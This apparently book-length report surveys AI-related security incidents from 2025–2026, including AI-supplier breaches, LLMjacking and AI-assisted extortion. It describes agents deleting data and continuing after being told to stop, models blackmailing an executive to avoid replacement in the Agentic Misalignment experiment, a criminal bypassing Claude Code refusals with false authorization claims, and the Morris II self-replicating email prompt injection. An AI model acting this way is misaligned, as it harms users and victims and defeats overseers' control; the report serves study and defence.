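In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, let an agent called OpenClaw manage her email after it had done well on a small practice inbox. In her real inbox, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued after she told it to stop, according to TechRadar. Her test was sensible, but it could not show how the agent would behave with a much larger inbox.

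Written rules also constrain an agent less than an employee, because an employee who broke one would face consequences and remember them, while an agent receives the rule only as more text. Crane's project had rules against destructive commands, and he cites an earlier case in which a Cursor user told the agent not to run anything. The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A Cursor team member admitted a critical bug in the mode meant to prevent this.

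The objection and the reply recommend much the same technical limits but disagree about supervision. Lemkin had given clear instructions and Grigorev was at the screen, but the agents still deleted their databases. Those precautions are usually enough for a new employee, and they should have been enough here if agents were merely careless users. Limits that work without anyone's attention did better. Rollback saved Lemkin's data, and a 48-hour delay on every deletion would have prevented the Saturday disruption for Crane's customers.

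Nobody has measured whether agents delete databases more often than people do for the same amount of work, and these incidents don't show that they do. Grigorev no longer lets the agent run Terraform. It can draft a plan, but he reads the plan and types the commands himself. This protects him only if he reads each plan more carefully than he did on 26 February.

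## Break-ins through AI suppliers, August 2025 to November 2026

Grigorev could stop his agent from running Terraform because it worked on his own computer with his own credentials. A company has less control over the credentials it gives to an AI supplier. The restaurant-equipment wholesaler's assistant probably runs on its maker's servers, so the maker needs standing access to the wholesaler's systems, as it does to its other customers' systems. The maker may also store transcripts of what employees typed, including any passwords they pasted in, and API keys for the models the assistant uses.

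A thief who breaks into the supplier may get keys to hundreds of companies, rather than just the wholesaler's data. The companies' systems will accept those keys because they belong to a program the companies chose to connect. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a company through a supplier, software package or extension it trusts.

### Salesloft Drift

Drift was a chat assistant that companies put on their websites to answer visitors and book sales meetings. Its owner, the sales-software company Salesloft, connected it to customers' Salesforce accounts so it could record these contacts. For each connection, Drift held an access token, which works without a password or a second login step until it expires or someone revokes it.

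An intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and downloaded code, according to Salesloft's summary of an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. The intruder then reached Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud service, took the customers' tokens, and used them from 8 to 18 August to copy data from one Salesforce account after another. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Google's threat researchers made the campaign public on 26 August and reported that the intruder had searched the copied records for more credentials, such as Amazon access keys and passwords.

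Google's researchers knew of more than 700 organizations that the theft might have affected. Many victims never published details, but Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, did. The thief had copied the text of its customer support cases, and when Cloudflare searched that text, it found 104 Cloudflare API tokens that customers had sent in. It saw no sign that anyone had misused the tokens, but it replaced them all. Extortionists later claimed to hold data from the Drift thefts.

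The thief did not fool a model or need to send Drift any messages. Tokens belonging to a calendar or newsletter program would have worked equally well. Drift matters here because an AI assistant is more useful when it can access more systems, so its supplier ends up with many such tokens.

### Altered extensions and packages

Attackers can also reach a supplier's customers by changing the software those customers install. In July 2025 someone added a hidden instruction to a popular code editor's extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, telling the assistant to wipe the user's computer and delete their cloud resources. According to Amazon's security bulletin, a GitHub token with overly broad permissions let an outsider add text to the extension's public code, which Amazon then released automatically. The instruction did not run because it contained a syntax error, and Amazon reported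 no damage to customers.

The attack on Nx, a tool for building large software projects, did cause damage. On 26 August 2025 attackers published altered versions of several Nx packages on npm, the main public store of JavaScript code. According to the maintainers' advisory, one of their automated jobs ran the title of a proposed code change as a command, which let the attackers steal the token for publishing packages.

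When a developer installed an altered version, a script collected GitHub and npm tokens, login keys and other secrets. It also looked for AI coding tools on the machine, including Claude Code and Google's Gemini, started them with permission requests switched off, and prompted them to list files that might contain passwords or cryptocurrency wallets. It then uploaded what it had found to a public page in the victim's GitHub account. The AI tools saved the attackers from writing a thorough search program, but the script could steal most of the obvious credentials without them. The Shai-Hulud worm spread through the same package store three weeks later.

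An MCP server is a small program that lets an AI agent use an outside service. In September 2025 an unknown developer added one line to postmark-mcp, an MCP server published on npm that let agents send email. The line sent a hidden copy of every message to the developer's address. An agent using the package would still have reported correctly that it had sent the email, so its report would not have revealed the copy. The first 15 versions had been harmless. Postmark, the email company the package was named after, said it was not involved. Koi Security, which found the line, estimated from download numbers and assumptions about use that hundreds of organizations had sent mail through the package.

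### Fireworks AI

These cases were separate, but in autumn 2026 break-ins at AI suppliers came within days of each other. Fireworks AI runs open models, which anyone may download, for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October 2026 it found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. The intruder had read environment variables, the settings a platform passes to a program when it starts, from some customers' jobs. Developers often keep passwords and API keys in these settings. Fireworks wrote at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or requests.

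On 9 November Fireworks published a longer list of stolen data. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the intruder had also taken account and billing information. In some accounts the theft included datasets and incomplete copies of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Fireworks disclosed another break-in, which began on 23 October when criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted its research machines. The next day they went through the provider to get into those machines and ran their own program, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks attributed the break-ins to a group that sells stolen access to AI models. It has not explained how the thief first got the company's internal credentials.

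Uber, Cursor and Notion each traced a breach to Fireworks. *Fireworks AI Breach*, by the security engineer Marc David (2026), compares the companies' notices. Uber had built a cloud storage area for Fireworks, and on 7 October someone used Fireworks' valid credentials to copy drivers' licence data from it without setting off Uber's alerts.

Fireworks had found the misuse of its credentials the day before but did not tell Uber until 9 October. Uber then cut the connection. It filed notices with state attorneys general on 10 November. Inc. Russia reports that Uber was informing nearly 150,000 drivers that thieves had taken their names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers.

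### From a shared folder to Cursor's extension store

Cursor, whose programming tool had run the agent at PocketOS, had given Fireworks a key to an online folder the two companies shared. The key could only read files, which would normally be a careful limit. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* describes what happened next, based on Cursor's account.

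The folder held records of sessions with Cursor's coding agent, mostly from 2025 and only from users who had not turned on privacy mode. A few records still contained credentials, which belonged to fewer than 0.01% of customers. The thief used some credentials in the folder to get into online services that Cursor's staff used, and found old code, support data and more credentials, which users had sent to the support team.

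On 29 October the thief used a stolen internal credential to put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the server that delivers extensions to Cursor's users. Cursor said the copies were available from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). Anyone who installed the extension in those 11 hours got software that tried to give the attacker remote access to the computer.

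Cursor said that at most 5,000 users could have received the altered extension. The attacker probably got into far fewer machines. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reports Cursor's explanation that an essential step needed administrator rights and would have failed on most computers. Cursor took its extension store offline, rebuilt it, and stopped sending requests to Fireworks. It found the last trace of the attacker on 1 November.

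### Notion's transcripts

Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, used Fireworks to run open models and to sort customers' questions to its AI assistant by topic. Notion used the sorted questions in a feature called Insights, which showed companies how their staff used AI. On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion about the intrusion. The next day, Notion cut its connection to Fireworks and deleted its files there.

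Notion's developers first thought the intruder had reached only made-up test data, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the data might include real records, and two days later Notion knew that the intruder had taken transcripts of conversations with its assistant.

The transcripts came from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Most had no author's name or workspace number attached, which limits the harm, but they still contained whatever people had typed. Samsung had feared such a leak in 2023. In this case, strangers got employees' conversations with an AI system through a supplier that Notion's staff had approved and the employees had probably never heard of.

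Marc David found no statement that a single intrusion caused all three losses. The Inc. Russia article begins the story with the attack on the cloud provider on 23 October, but that attack can't explain Uber's loss, which happened 16 days earlier.

### Railway, step by step

Railway, the hosting company where PocketOS had lost its database in April, published the most detailed account of the autumn break-ins. It runs customers' programs on its servers and stores their environment variables in encrypted form. At 07:28 UTC on 20 October 2026, an intruder began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the machines that turn customers' code into running programs. These machines process code from several customers at once and are supposed to keep each customer's code separate. The flaw let the intruder read files outside the permitted area, including one that contained a credential.

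Railway had meant that credential only for jobs such as uploading finished programs. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports that the intruder tried it on several systems without success until an internal work-scheduling system accepted it. There the intruder found the stored histories of 353 builds and a copy of Railway's own source code. The code revealed a mistake in how Railway's release system checked identities, which the intruder exploited to reach a machine with a credential that could decrypt customers' variables (iTnews gives the same sequence).

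Railway's engineers noticed the intruder at 13:58 UTC, six and a half hours into what TechRadar describes as a 26-hour battle. Railway called the hours that followed a "contest of agent speed", and *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) dates the end of the access to 09:24 UTC the next morning. Railway believes the intruder was using AI models with their safety restrictions removed, but it has not published the evidence.

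The intruder obtained and decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of customers' workspaces (about 100,000). The intruder also took tokens for other services, such as GitHub, that 1,852 users had linked to their accounts. According to Railway's database logs, the intruder's queries selected variables whose names matched those of AI providers' keys, and favoured customers who had stored many variables.

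On the day it removed the intruder, Railway told all customers to replace every key they had stored with it. According to Cooper (2026), in *Security Disclosure*, Railway also asked AI providers to cancel the keys. At the same time, it stopped all new releases of customers' programs while it investigated. A program usually has to restart to pick up a new key, so some customers may have had to choose between leaving a stolen key active and letting their program fail.

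### Who paid for the stolen keys

Railway estimates that strangers used about $740,000 worth of AI services on its customers' stolen keys. According to iTnews, Amazon and Google began refunding customers under their fraud policies. OpenAI and SpaceXAI were deciding case by case, and Anthropic was still in talks when Railway published its report. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through one account, kept to its no-refund policy. Railway promised to cover any charges the providers would not refund.

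That promise was worth a lot to Railway's customers, but they could not have counted on it. The provider cannot easily tell a thief's requests from the owner's, so it charges the owner first. Refund policies may not cover other losses. People on social media claimed that thieves had used keys stored at Railway to take about $371,000 in cryptocurrency, but nobody has independently confirmed this.

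### Counting the platforms

The security company Wiz listed nine AI developer platforms that had disclosed break-ins during October, from Fireworks on 6 October to Northflank on 30 October. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) found no shared flaw or supplier linking the break-ins. Fireworks, Lightning AI and Zeabur blamed stolen credentials, and Warp suspected an outside supplier.

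OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, attributed the breach to one of its own old systems. It said the attackers had taken API keys and other secrets from more than 1% of its customers, according to UA.News' *Railway urges users to rotate secret keys after cyberattack*. Some users later reported bills of hundreds or thousands of dollars.

Northflank, a hosting company like Railway, learned of its break-in from Wiz. It told customers to assume that the thieves had all their environment variables and to replace every credential. Later it confirmed that some customers had reported strangers using their AI keys. Trigger.dev, a service for running background tasks, announced a break-in on 1 November but gave no technical details at first. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) also reports a break-in at WorkOS, which sells login systems to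 other software companies.

Wiz's list had reached 14 platforms by early November, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), and then grew to 15. On 23 November, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) wrote in *Agentic Attacks* that suppliers had disclosed twenty more related incidents since the October post. That would make 29 in all if Wiz counted them the same way, but "related incidents" may be a broader category than AI platforms. Wiz sells protection against such attacks, so a longer list is good for its business, but the entries it named are the victims' own disclosures, which anyone can check.

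The attackers' tools may help explain the speed of the wave. Several victims described groups of AI agents working through their systems, and the blockchain company Chainstack named ARTEX, a free program that uses AI agents to look for weaknesses and try stolen credentials. ARTEX has hundreds of modified versions and many unrelated users. McCarthy and Ramati warn against treating everything done with it as one campaign.

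### LLMjacking

LLMjacking is the use or resale of a company's access to AI models with stolen credentials, while the company pays the bill. The security firm Sysdig coined the word in May 2024. In the year before the October wave, the practice grew from a few cases into a trade. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by Google's threat researchers and Mandiant, describes this trade based on Mandiant's work for victims in finance, retail, technology and transport.

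Some thieves search public code on GitHub for API keys that programmers left there by mistake. More often, thieves steal a cloud credential, such as a key that lets a program act on a company's account, and use it to reach the AI services. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* reports that in several cases the victim had AI services switched off, and the thieves turned them on. A company can therefore be billed for AI services without having used any itself. In one intrusion, the attacker exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to AI models, to turn an ordinary key into an administrator's. Other attackers reached the AI firm Mercor through LiteLLM.

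Next they check that the key works by sending requests too small to set off an alarm. Read and McCarthy followed two companies' keys stolen from one of the October platforms. Within half an hour of the theft, someone tested each key with one request from a home internet address. The request was for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which failed, and then for Claude Opus 5.5, which worked. For days afterwards the keys received only 14 to 120 requests a day, apparently to confirm that they were still valid.

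The first key went into heavy use after four days and the second after seven. A customer who replaced the keys before the heavy use began would have paid almost nothing, but that depends on the supplier warning them in time. Uber waited three days to hear from Fireworks.

Thieves can sell working keys to services that Google calls LLM Mixers, which pool stolen access from many victims and route paying customers' requests through it, switching keys as victims cancel them. One such service, Jet Night, offered unlimited use of what it claimed were the most advanced models for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate subscription. Google infers from the price that Jet Night could only make money with stolen keys. Jet Night told customers on Telegram about several outages, which probably happened because victims had found the thefts and cancelled their keys.

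| Stolen access | Requests | Time | Average per second | Cost to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company followed by Wiz | About 800,000 | 30 hours | 7 | Over $100,000 together with the next case |
| Second company followed by Wiz | About 1.7 million | 13 hours | 36 | See above |
| Victim whose keys supplied Jet Night | Over 500,000 | Under 8 hours | At least 17 | Nearly $1 million |

The number of requests is a poor guide to the cost. The roughly 1.7 million successful requests in Wiz's two cases cost around six cents each at list prices, while Jet Night's victim paid almost $2 per request. Jet Night's requests probably involved longer texts and more expensive models, since providers charge by the amount of text.

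Mandiant saw charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million before victims cut off access. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that costs can reach six figures in six minutes. At the rate charges grew for Jet Night's victim, they would have reached $100,000 in about 48 minutes, and most companies check their bills less often than that.

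These figures come from victims who called in Mandiant or whose keys Wiz could trace, so the typical case is likely to be less severe. Google owns both firms and also sells access to AI models.

### Claims that thieves were copying models

Two of the October victims, OpenCode and CommandCode, said the thieves wanted the keys for distillation, which means training a model on a commercial model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Railway suspects that someone bought its customers' keys for the same purpose, but it has not established whether the intruder ran the resale services involved. Read and McCarthy write that demand from distillation helps drive the market, and mention allegations against Chinese AI laboratories.

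Nobody has published evidence that settles this. The thieves preferred expensive models, and Anthropic's Opus models accounted for three quarters of the successful requests in Wiz's first case. Someone copying a model would make the same choice, but so would programmers who had paid Jet Night for the best coding assistant available.

Other behaviour in the same case is weak evidence of resale. Before the heavy use began, the thieves sent one request to each model they could find, including DeepSeek, Kimi and other open models. A reseller would want a wide range of models to offer, whereas someone who wanted to copy an open model could download it. To establish distillation, an investigator would need to see the requests and find out who received the answers. Providers may keep enough records to test the wider suspicion about Chinese models, although TechRadar calls it impossible to prove.

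### Old ways in and a new market

The break-ins mostly relied on old methods. Chainstack's intruder used an AI agent and got in through a monitoring tool that staff had set up for a test and left open to the internet with its default administrator password, according to The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026). Through that tool, the intruder obtained credentials for the live system. The Morris worm had also exploited obvious passwords. At Uber and in the Drift thefts, the credentials were valid, and the companies had permitted the actions taken with them.

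Railway's intruder used a previously unknown flaw, which no one could have patched in advance, but it yielded only a credential for uploading programs. The intruder then relied on a scheduling system that accepted the credential although it had no reason to, and on a misconfigured identity check. The token used to delete PocketOS's database had been too powerful in much the same way, but the October intruder was deliberately looking for such credentials.

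The market for stolen AI model keys is newer. Someone who steals a customer list has to find a buyer or threaten the owner, but a thief with a working model key earns money as soon as a reseller's subscribers start using it. Criminals had rented out other people's computers since Sobig, and had used stolen cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency. Mining brings in money slowly, but criminals can use a stolen AI key to consume hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of service overnight.

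Jamie Collier of Google's threat research group told journalists in Warsaw that he had seen only a handful of such incidents at the start of 2026. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*, which quotes him, reports that the average price of AI accounts on criminal forums more than doubled during the year. Collier added that criminals pay little for a private person's account but more for a company's.

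Small hosting firms are worth attacking even if their own data has no value to attackers, because their customers store AI keys with them. Zeabur, one of the nine platforms on Wiz's first list, announced that it would close because of a break-in.

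## Extortion with stolen company data, 2025 to 2026

Stolen contracts or payroll files are often worth more to the company that lost them than to any other buyer. Headlines about "AI extortion" in 2025 and 2026 covered three kinds of case. In some, criminals stole data through a company's AI tools and then made an ordinary extortion demand. In others, they broke in by whatever route they could find and used an AI model to help run the extortion. A few headlines concerned an AI system that made a threat on its own, which has happened mostly in experiments.

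### LiteLLM and Mercor

LiteLLM, which routes requests to AI models, often runs on machines that hold valuable API keys. On 24 March 2026 an attacker put two altered versions on PyPI, the main public store of Python code. These versions stole credentials. NHS Digital (2026), the technology body of England's health service, warned that the hidden code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM, and could survive a restart.

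Accounts differ on how long the bad versions of LiteLLM were available. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, put it at about 40 minutes in *Security Townhall Updates*. NHS Digital's alert lists the upload at 10:39 UTC and the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours later. A company checking whether an automatic update could have fetched the bad versions should use the longer period.

One of the companies that installed them was Mercor, a start-up that recruits specialists to help train AI models. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026), and Mercor told the magazine that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to people whose data the thief took, Mercor writes that it detected the activity quickly, but it dates the intruder's access to 24–30 March, a period of up to a week.

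The hacking gang Lapsus$ claimed on its website to have Mercor's data. Smalley notes in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* that reports tied the LiteLLM attack to a different group, TeamPCP. Nobody has publicly established whether or how the data got from TeamPCP to Lapsus$.

| Question | What Mercor confirmed | What others claimed |
|---|---|---|
| How did the thief get in? | Through the altered LiteLLM | No competing account |
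| How much did the thief take? | Sensitive data of a "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | About 4 terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code (Lapsus$) |
| What did it include? | Personal information of some experts, very limited customer information, no employee data | Interview recordings, facial data and screenshots of contractors' computers (lawsuits) |
| Did Mercor pay? | No statement about a demand or payment | Mercor negotiated and paid (Lapsus$) |

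Mercor's side of the table comes mainly from the closing statement by Mercor (2026) on 25 June. The amount of data stolen is the gang's claim, as reported by SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Both accounts can be true, because source code and video take up a lot of space without revealing many people's identity documents, and a company may count only the kinds of data that the law requires it to report.

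The claim of a payment is much weaker. It appears in *Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach*, an anonymous analysis based on two sample files that Lapsus$ had made public, and no independent source has confirmed it. A gang also gains from telling future victims that earlier ones paid.

Whether or not Mercor paid a ransom, it faced consequences that paying is supposed to prevent. By 23 April, it faced at least seven class-action lawsuits, whose claims it disputes, and Meta had paused its work with Mercor, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). In June, Mercor wrote that all the leading AI laboratories had since increased their work with it.

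LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced a clean version on 30 March, built by a new release system with isolated environments and stronger checks. Attackers got into the release system again on 21 October. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the version the attackers released also stole credentials.

### The Salesforce deadline

In early October 2025 a criminal alliance calling itself Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters opened a website that named about 40 companies and threatened to publish their Salesforce records. It also demanded money from Salesforce, which refused to pay. The deadline was 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on 10 October, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. News reports then said the group had leaked data from six companies.

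Much of the data the group threatened to publish came from a campaign in which callers posing as technical support persuaded employees to connect a malicious program to their company's Salesforce account. People often connect the demands with the theft of access tokens from Drift, the sales chat assistant, two months earlier, and the group did claim to hold data from the Drift thefts too. The Australian airline Qantas, one of the six, had lost its data through a call centre more than a month before the Drift thefts began, with no AI tool involved.

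Most of the named companies did not appear in the leak, but that doesn't show that they paid. Gangs exaggerate what they hold, and may keep data back to sell or to use in another threat.

### An extortion campaign run with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from potentially 17 or more organizations in about a month, for use in extortion. The targets included government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

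The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions, which falsely claimed that he was testing the security of clients under official contracts. The file also set out his preferred methods, but Claude Code still made many of the decisions. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected credentials inside the networks it entered, and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. The stolen material included patient records, bank details and a defence contractor's export-controlled documents.

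The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files rather than encrypting them. Claude Code went through the stolen financial data to work out how much to demand. It also drew up "profit plans" that compared threatening the organization with selling its data or threatening individuals named in it, such as large donors. The ransom notes it wrote included the victim's financial figures and number of employees, and threats based on the regulations of the victim's industry. The notes gave the victim 48 to 72 hours to pay and appeared when its computers started up.

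Anthropic puts the demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin in one place, but says elsewhere that they occasionally exceeded $500,000. It doesn't report whether anyone paid. The ransom notes and plans it published are simulated, so they show the method but not the actual wording. Outsiders can't check the number of victims because Anthropic named none of them and only it has the session records. Anthropic banned the accounts and began developing a tool to detect similar activity.

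The same kind of cover story still worked a year later. In late June 2026 a suspected ransomware operator used Claude Code against six organizations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026), which draws on research by the Israeli security company Gambit Security. In one intrusion the model refused to continue because the system was live and authorization was unconfirmed. The operator opened a new session and claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Suppliers can't simply refuse all such requests because honest security testers make them too.

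At another victim, the operator asked which databases mattered most, and Claude picked out the live production database and the store of client documents. Claude was less useful at an Australian energy utility, where it uploaded an edited firewall configuration and the firewall became unreachable, which doesn't help an intruder who wants to copy files unnoticed.

### The Israeli company

In November 2026, Israel's Channel 12 reported a case in which an AI agent had also advised hackers on their extortion demand. Israel National News' *How Russian hackers tried to extort $500,000 from an Israeli company* has the most detailed account of the exchange. The hackers had taken about half a million files from a large company, including financial reports, bank account details and personal information about its executives. They asked an agent how much the company could pay. It answered about $500,000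 and helped them draft the demand.

A representative replied that his manager would never approve such a sum. He said that he was willing to negotiate, and that experts had told the company such an attack usually cost $60,000 to $80,000, which is 12% to 16% of the demand. The hackers gave the reply to the agent, which concluded that the company was open to negotiation, as the representative had said. It advised them to present the payment as "insurance" against the damage of a leak, rather than as a penalty.

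All the distinctive details of the case, including the agent's estimate and its advice, come from Gambit Security, which investigated it. Gambit sells protection for corporate networks, so it profits from alarming cases. The victim is anonymous, and nobody has said whether it paid. Accounts also differ on who the attackers were, with Israel National News describing a group and the Israeli site NEWSru.co.il (2026) a single hacker.

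An earlier Gambit finding had better support. Gambit found a server that a gang called Aur0ra had accidentally left open, containing 28 chat sessions between the gang and Cursor's AI agent. Reuters read part of the chats and identified six victims, and a second security firm, CloudSek, published its own report, according to The Times of Israel's *Tel Aviv-based firm helps uncover Russian-speaking hackers’ use of SpaceX’s AI tool*. That makes Gambit more credible on the November case, but it isn't evidence of what happened in that case.

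### What reading, pricing and bargaining cost

Uren (2026), in *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations*, reports that fewer victims of data extortion are paying, and that gangs are using AI to make up for the lost income in two ways. The gangs INC and Lynx, which he links to an AI-driven hacking campaign, break into more companies. FulcrumSec, a group that appeared around September 2025, uses simple break-in methods and tries to get more from each victim.

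AI probably helps extortionists most by making stolen files faster and cheaper to read. A person who spent one minute on each of half a million files would need about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work. If each file held a thousand tokens and a model charged $3 per million, the model could read them all for about $1,500. FulcrumSec may not have paid even that much, because it claimed that it had ChatGPT summarize data stolen from the technology company Avnet using an OpenAI key also taken from Avnet.

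Before AI could read documents in bulk, a thief with a terabyte of them often knew little more than their file names. FulcrumSec claims to have taken 700,717 files from the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. It told a journalist that AI agents had analysed the company's private research models and that the data could save a competitor three to five years of development. Its first demand was $25 million. The group had a motive to exaggerate the estimate, but the threat is still much more specific than simply claiming to have the files.

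The way criminals set ransom demands has changed less. Chats leaked from the ransomware gang Conti in 2022 showed that its staff already looked up victims' revenue before naming a sum. An AI model lets a lone criminal do similar research, and it can also use the victim's internal financial records. Those records show how much a company could pay, but whether it pays depends on how much a leak would hurt and whether payment would prevent it.

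Models also help extortionists negotiate by writing fluent letters in the victim's language at any hour. The security firm GuidePoint believes that the gang DragonForce uses them to invent plausible ways to pressure victims, and Uren reports that the gang has claimed to employ lawyers. There is no public evidence that a model's advice has led a victim to pay more.

An AI model also doesn't give extortionists a reputation. Joseph Popp's 1989 disk and the later CryptoLocker offered to restore victims' access to their own files, and victims could check whether that happened. A company that pays for silence gets only a promise, so it has to believe that the gang usually keeps its word. DragonForce and FulcrumSec have a record of obtaining payments. Uren contrasts them with two lone hackers who used AI, one to break into nine Mexican government agencies and the other to break into at least 14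 companies, and then struggled to make money from it.

The security firm Sysdig described an attack in July 2026, which it named JADEPUFFER, as run entirely by a language model. The program encrypted files but did not save or send the keys, so a victim who paid could not have recovered them. The payment address in its ransom note was the example address from Bitcoin's documentation. ZeroFox (2026), another security company, expects autonomous agents to keep producing unworkable demands for now, though an attentive criminal could correct this fault in minutes.

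Breaking in is also getting cheaper. Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, estimates the cost of the attacks in a campaign that Gambit reconstructed from the criminal's server. That criminal stole card numbers and made no demands, but at such prices an extortionist could afford to attack many companies that refuse to pay.

Backups give less protection against extortion than they used to, because fewer cases involve encryption. Unit 42's *Out of the Crypt* (2026) found encryption in 78% of the extortion cases it handled in 2025, down from around 90% or more. A Gambit researcher recommended good backups after the Israeli case. Backups let a company restore encrypted or deleted files, but they can't stop anyone from publishing a stolen copy.

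### When the AI system makes the threat

In all these cases people chose to threaten the victim. Most headlines about AI systems blackmailing their owners go back to *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment that Aengus Lynch and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published in June 2025. They gave a model control of an email account at a fictional company and gave it the goal of promoting American competitiveness. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model at five o'clock that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. The model could email anyone. In many runs it threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the plan.

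Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each made the threat in 96 of 100 runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the executive had no plan to replace the model and the company's aims did not conflict with the model's goal, the models almost never made the threat. An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced a rate of 96% to 37%.

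These percentages don't predict what an office assistant will do, because the researchers deliberately left the model few other ways to protect its goal. They also acknowledged that placing the secret so close to the replacement plan might have suggested using it. When they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it made the threat in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. Either the model behaves worse when it believes the stakes are real, or its written statements about its beliefs are unreliable.

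Francesca Gomez repeated the scenario later in 2025 with ten models. Without safeguards, the models blackmailed the executive in about 39% of runs on average. The rate fell to about 1% when the agent could report its concern to someone outside the chain of command, with a guaranteed pause and an independent review. Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onwards never blackmail anyone in this test. That is a large improvement, but the test may overstate it, because the scenario is now famous and newer models are better at recognizing tests.

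Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it had seen no such behaviour in real use, and no well-documented case of a company threatened by its own agent has become public since. The closest event involved Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python charting library Matplotlib. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an AI agent, which then published a blog post attacking his character and accusing him of prejudice. The agent asked for no money and gave no warning beforehand, and the anonymous person who ran it later denied ordering the post.

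## Attacks and agents that crossed from one organization to another, 2024 to 2026

An agent attacked Scott Shambaugh in a blog post, though he had no connection with the person who ran it. Companies' AI systems read mail, install software and visit websites from other organizations, so an attack or mistake at one organization can also affect another. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers built worms that spread with the help of language models, criminals released a real worm into the software package supply chain, and agents that OpenAI was testing broke into a company that had no part in the test.

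### Morris II

In 2023 Greshake and colleagues predicted that an email assistant might pass an attacker's command on to other people's assistants. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi described a working version in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024). They named it Morris II after the 1988 Morris worm, partly because students at Cornell University developed both.

Morris II attacks assistants that store incoming mail and search it for related messages whenever they draft a new one. The attacker sends one email containing a prompt that gets the model to treat the email's text as instructions. The prompt tells the model to copy the whole prompt into whatever it writes and to add something harmful, such as private details from other emails. Nothing happens until the employee who received it asks the assistant to write to someone else. If the search then fetches the attacker's email, the draft contains the private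 details and a copy of the prompt. When the employee sends the draft, the recipient's assistant stores it, and the attack can repeat there without further action by the attacker.

The private details go to whoever gets the next email, not to the attacker, because the prompt affects what the assistant writes but not who receives it. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the aim as embarrassing people or spreading spam and propaganda. A criminal who wants data to sell would get more from an attack like EchoLeak, which could send data to the attacker's own server.

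The team first tested the worm on 50 emails from one author's account, with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro writing the replies. The victims were virtual computers on the researchers' laptops. In another experiment, they hid a prompt in a picture by changing its pixels very slightly, and the open model LLaVA then classified an advertisement as mail to forward.

For a revised version of the paper, the researchers used emails from 20 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Each mailbox held 100 real emails and the attacker's. An attempt succeeded only if the search fetched the attacker's email, the model copied the prompt word for word, and the draft contained at least one private detail. When the search fetched 20 emails at a time, about 20% of replies and expanded drafts met all three conditions. At that rate, the chance that at least one of ten such emails spreads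 the worm is about 89% (1 − 0.8^10), if the emails are independent. The rate was lower for emails written from a subject line alone. Those subject lines did not mention Enron, while the attacker's email opened with a paragraph about the company.

The researchers also passed the prompt along a chain of 20 employees' assistants. Up to the eleventh step, the model copied the prompt and leaked data in more than 90% of cases. The rate then fell to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many emails the model had to read. The test always gave the model the attacker's email, so these rates leave out the chance that the search misses it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied the prompt almost every time throughout the chain, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell to 64% by the end.

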